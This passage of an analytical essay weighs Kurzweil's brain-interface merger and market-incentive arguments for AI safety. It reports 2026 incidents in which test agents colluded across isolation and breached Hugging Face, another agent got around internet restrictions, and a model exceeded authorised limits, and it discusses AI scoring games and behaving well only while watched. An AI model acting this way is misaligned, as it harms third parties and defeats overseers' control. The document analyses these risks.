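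The figure of 10 bits per second is disputed. Zheng and Meister's own survey includes 39 bits per second for speech across 17 languages and 28 to 45 for reading. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) puts the step-by-step part of human thought at tens of bits per second. Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, published by the implant maker Paradromics, puts the limit below 50. In The New York Times (2024), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei objected that the estimate omits the unconscious signals that keep people upright when they walk, but he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". A limit of 50 would not change the argument much, since computers improve fivefold in about three years at Kurzweil's doubling time.

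Musk has said that Neuralink is meant to let people live in symbiosis with AI, because fingers are too slow for communicating with it. Zheng and Meister predict that even with the implant, his brain would communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that a telephone would be fast enough for this.

A person joined to a superintelligence at 10 bits per second could send it 576,000 bits in a 16-hour waking day. That is about 115,000 words of English, the length of a long novel, and plenty for telling the machine what the person wants. But if the machine made a thousand yes-or-no decisions a second, the person could make at most 1 percent of them, and if it became a thousand times faster, at most 0.001 percent. The rest would depend on whether the machine understood the person's instructions and aimed to follow them, just as they would if it were a separate system.

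Zheng and Meister expect something similar on the roads. Once the last human driver has retired, engineers could rebuild roads for machines that think at thousands of bits per second, and people, who think far more slowly, would be wise to keep off them.

### Adding capacity instead of speed

Kurzweil can reply that he wants to extend the brain itself, so the speed at which it communicates with a computer is irrelevant. Simulated neurons would work as further layers of the neocortex, and their signals would not have to pass through speech or conscious choice. Zheng and Meister's figures are consistent with this. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and a single neuron in the cortex sends about as much information as the whole person expresses. A link deep inside the brain could therefore carry far more than 10 bits per second.

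*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) expresses this idea as a sum. If the brain's processing capacity is Φ and the machine adds ΔΦ, the joined system has

Φ + ΔΦ

ΔΦ has no upper limit if the engineering is good enough, which is a good answer to the objection that slow speech makes enhancement impossible. But the sum would be just as large for a person and a computer connected by a keyboard, because it measures the total amount of processing, not whether the two parts work as one mind or which of them decides.

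In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) explains why more electrodes don't necessarily give a person more control. He distinguishes between the signals a device can record, the mental states that software can identify from them, and what the person confirms as their own choice. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims more than 200 bits per second for its implant, but that figure describes what the device can carry, not what anyone has said or done with it. Jiang allows that the brain may contain a faster stream of plans and meanings than behaviour reveals, but nobody has measured it.

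Even if such a stream exists, reading it would be risky. An implant that reads deeply enough will pick up words a person considered and rejected, or a movement they were about to cancel, and the system will sometimes act on these unless it waits for the person to confirm each decision. Waiting keeps the person in control but limits the system to the speed at which the person decides, so users competing with one another would be tempted to skip the confirmation. Vinge expected owners to loosen the controls on a confined machine for much the same reason.

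### Would a mostly machine mind keep human goals?

A small part of a mind can sometimes direct a much larger one. Hunger, for example, involves no planning, but people use their whole intelligence to satisfy it. In a merged mind, the biological brain might likewise supply the wishes while the machine worked out how to fulfil them. If that worked, it would hardly matter that the brain was only a thousandth or a millionth of the whole.

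But hunger and intelligence evolved together in a body that dies if it doesn't eat. A company would have trained the machine part of a merged mind for the company's own purposes, and that part might be able to run without the brain. If the person were disconnected for a day, a machine that simply stopped would be a tool, but one that kept planning and acting would have goals of its own, which might have been guiding the merged mind all along.

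Bostrom argues that agents have a reason to preserve their goals. A merged mind that began with human goals would try to keep them as it grew. But a machine component with slightly different goals would try to keep those too, and it would be much more capable than the human part. The result depends on the machine's goals when the two are connected, so its makers would have to solve the alignment problem beforehand, or at least enough of it for the person to connect safely.

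Kurzweil might say that people's goals have always changed as they learned, and that a merged person who came to want new things would have grown up. Some changes would surely be of this kind, but they would be hard to tell apart from manipulation, because the person judging the change would be using the same machinery that produced it. Humans could also be the manipulators. Nielsen worries that companies or regulators in charge of brain interfaces could reshape people's thoughts.

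Merging could still give people a stake in the success of advanced AI, and might let some of them understand it better. It could also be a good way to use a machine that is already trustworthy, but that leaves open how the machine would become trustworthy.

### When buyers can make AI safer

Kurzweil's market argument is easier to test, because AI companies already have customers. On this argument, users stop paying for a system that lies to them or ruins their work, so companies that want to stay in business try to prevent such behaviour.

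Market incentives have worked to some extent. Nielsen, who is no optimist, describes how early chatbots often insulted people or behaved inappropriately until developers trained them on human judgements of their answers. This training made ChatGPT much more polite and helped it become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history. Nielsen calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety" because companies pay for it to improve their products.

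ChatGPT's success also shows a limit of market incentives, because it helped set off a race to build more powerful systems. Nielsen argues that the market rewards companies more for giving AI systems greater freedom to act than for making them safe. For example, a personal assistant that can book flights and spend money is worth more than one that can only make suggestions.

The market can prevent a harm only if buyers suffer from it, notice it in time, and are free to choose something safer. Large risks from AI often don't meet these conditions.

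Much of the harm from an AI system may fall on people other than its owner. Suppose a system earns its owner $10 million a year and has a one in a thousand chance each year of doing $100 billion of damage to others. The expected damage is $100 million a year, ten times the profit, but the owner still gains by using it. Making the owner pay for the damage might not help. If the owner is a company worth $5 billion, it can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million a year, half the profit.

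Some buyers also want a system because it will do harm. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt retrained an open model for a few hundred dollars so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. A company that refuses such customers loses a few sales, and they can look for a less careful supplier.

Other faults stay hidden until many people use a system. If a fault appears once in a million uses, a thousand tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding it, while a hundred million uses will reveal it about a hundred times. Finding faults through use is often good enough for an ordinary product, because the company can fix the fault and compensate the victims, but it is no use if a single failure is irreversible. A misaligned superintelligence would be worse still, since by Bostrom's argument it would have a reason to behave perfectly until misbehaviour served its goals better.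 Until then, customers would have no complaints and the market would reward its maker. By the time customers did complain, the system might be hard to withdraw. Nielsen compares this with trying to turn off Facebook, which has become part of how society works and has powerful interests behind it.

Buyers who are racing a rival cannot freely choose the safer system. In the TIME essay, Kurzweil himself asks whether people would want their own side to observe a ban on autonomous weapons if an enemy did not, and he gives this concern as the main reason the campaign for a ban has made little headway. An army that thinks this way will buy the more dangerous system even if it understands the danger. Companies in a close race are under similar pressure, though they can lose customers.

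### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's separate investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

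Market pressure could hardly have prevented this attack, because the victim was a third party and the attack happened during a test, before any customer could judge how the agents behaved. OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to the agents.

The incident is also evidence that large numbers of AI systems can go far beyond what their developers intended. It is weaker evidence about the goals a superintelligence would have. OpenAI had asked these agents to practise hacking, so they were more likely to hack something than most AI systems are. METR thought they had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. That fits the theory that agents adopt harmful means to harmless ends, but it also fits the simpler explanation that training had taught them to seek a high score. These agents left traces that investigators could follow, but a far more intelligent system might not.

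OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The company also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, another agent got around its internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause, covering training, testing and use with outside tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

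Anthropic had trouble as well when its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of the riskier training for several weeks.

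These pauses are evidence against the most pessimistic view of competition, that no company in a race can ever risk stopping, but they don't show that customers made the companies stop. Both companies had harmed outsiders and had reason to fear lawsuits and new laws, and many of their staff take the risks seriously. Kurzweil's argument depends on commercial pressure in particular, because he expects it to keep working at every step toward superintelligence.

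His best evidence is OpenAI's decision to shelve the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits that users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). An assistant that exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so the company's interests matched the public's in this case. But the tests had found this fault, and the decision is little evidence that market incentives would protect people from faults that tests miss, or from a model whose misbehaviour would hurt only people who don't buy it.

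The pauses were also short enough to set a company back only slightly. If AI capability doubles every sixteen months, a two-week pause gives a rival that carries on a lead of about 2 percent. If it doubles every month, as it might in an intelligence explosion, the same pause gives the rival a lead of 38 percent. Pausing would therefore set a company back most when it mattered most. Anthropic had already weakened its commitment in February. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

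Anthropic's pause also did not visibly slow its progress in METR's November estimate, although a pause of a few weeks in one kind of training would be hard to see in a yearly average.

Rivals could stop without falling behind if they all agreed to stop. On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary, and the Associated Press (2026) described it in a headline as a promise to "self-police". Auditors could help if they found hidden faults and published them, since buyers and insurers could then react. But the accord does little to end the race, because a company that thinks its rivals are cheating can break it without a legal penalty.

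### Evidence that would favour either side

A useful test of the merger would be to give people the same AI system through either an implant or an ordinary screen and ask them to solve the same difficult problems. If the implant group did much better, Kurzweil's idea of extra layers would become far more plausible. If it did no better, the implant would just be a more convenient interface. Confirmed measurements of people making choices at well above 50 bits per second would also be strong evidence against Zheng and Meister's limit.

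A merged human and machine could perform better without the person being in charge. To test whether the person is in control, researchers could have users change their goal halfway through a task, without announcing it, and see whether the merged system follows the new goal or the old one. They could also check whether the person's share of the important decisions shrinks as the machine improves.

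The strongest evidence for the market argument would be a company holding back a profitable system that was safe for its customers but dangerous to others, even with a competitor a few weeks behind. Higher insurance premiums or lost contracts after an incident would also support it, because they would tie the harm to the company's income. If a company instead released a model that it knew exceeded its instructions, and explained that its rivals were about to do the same, Kurzweil's supporters should become much less confident in the argument.

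People who fear misalignment should also be willing to change their minds if tests show several generations of increasingly capable models staying within their instructions more and more reliably. Outsiders would have to run the tests, and the models would have to be unable to tell them from real use. The last condition is the hardest to meet because more capable models are better at noticing when they are being tested.
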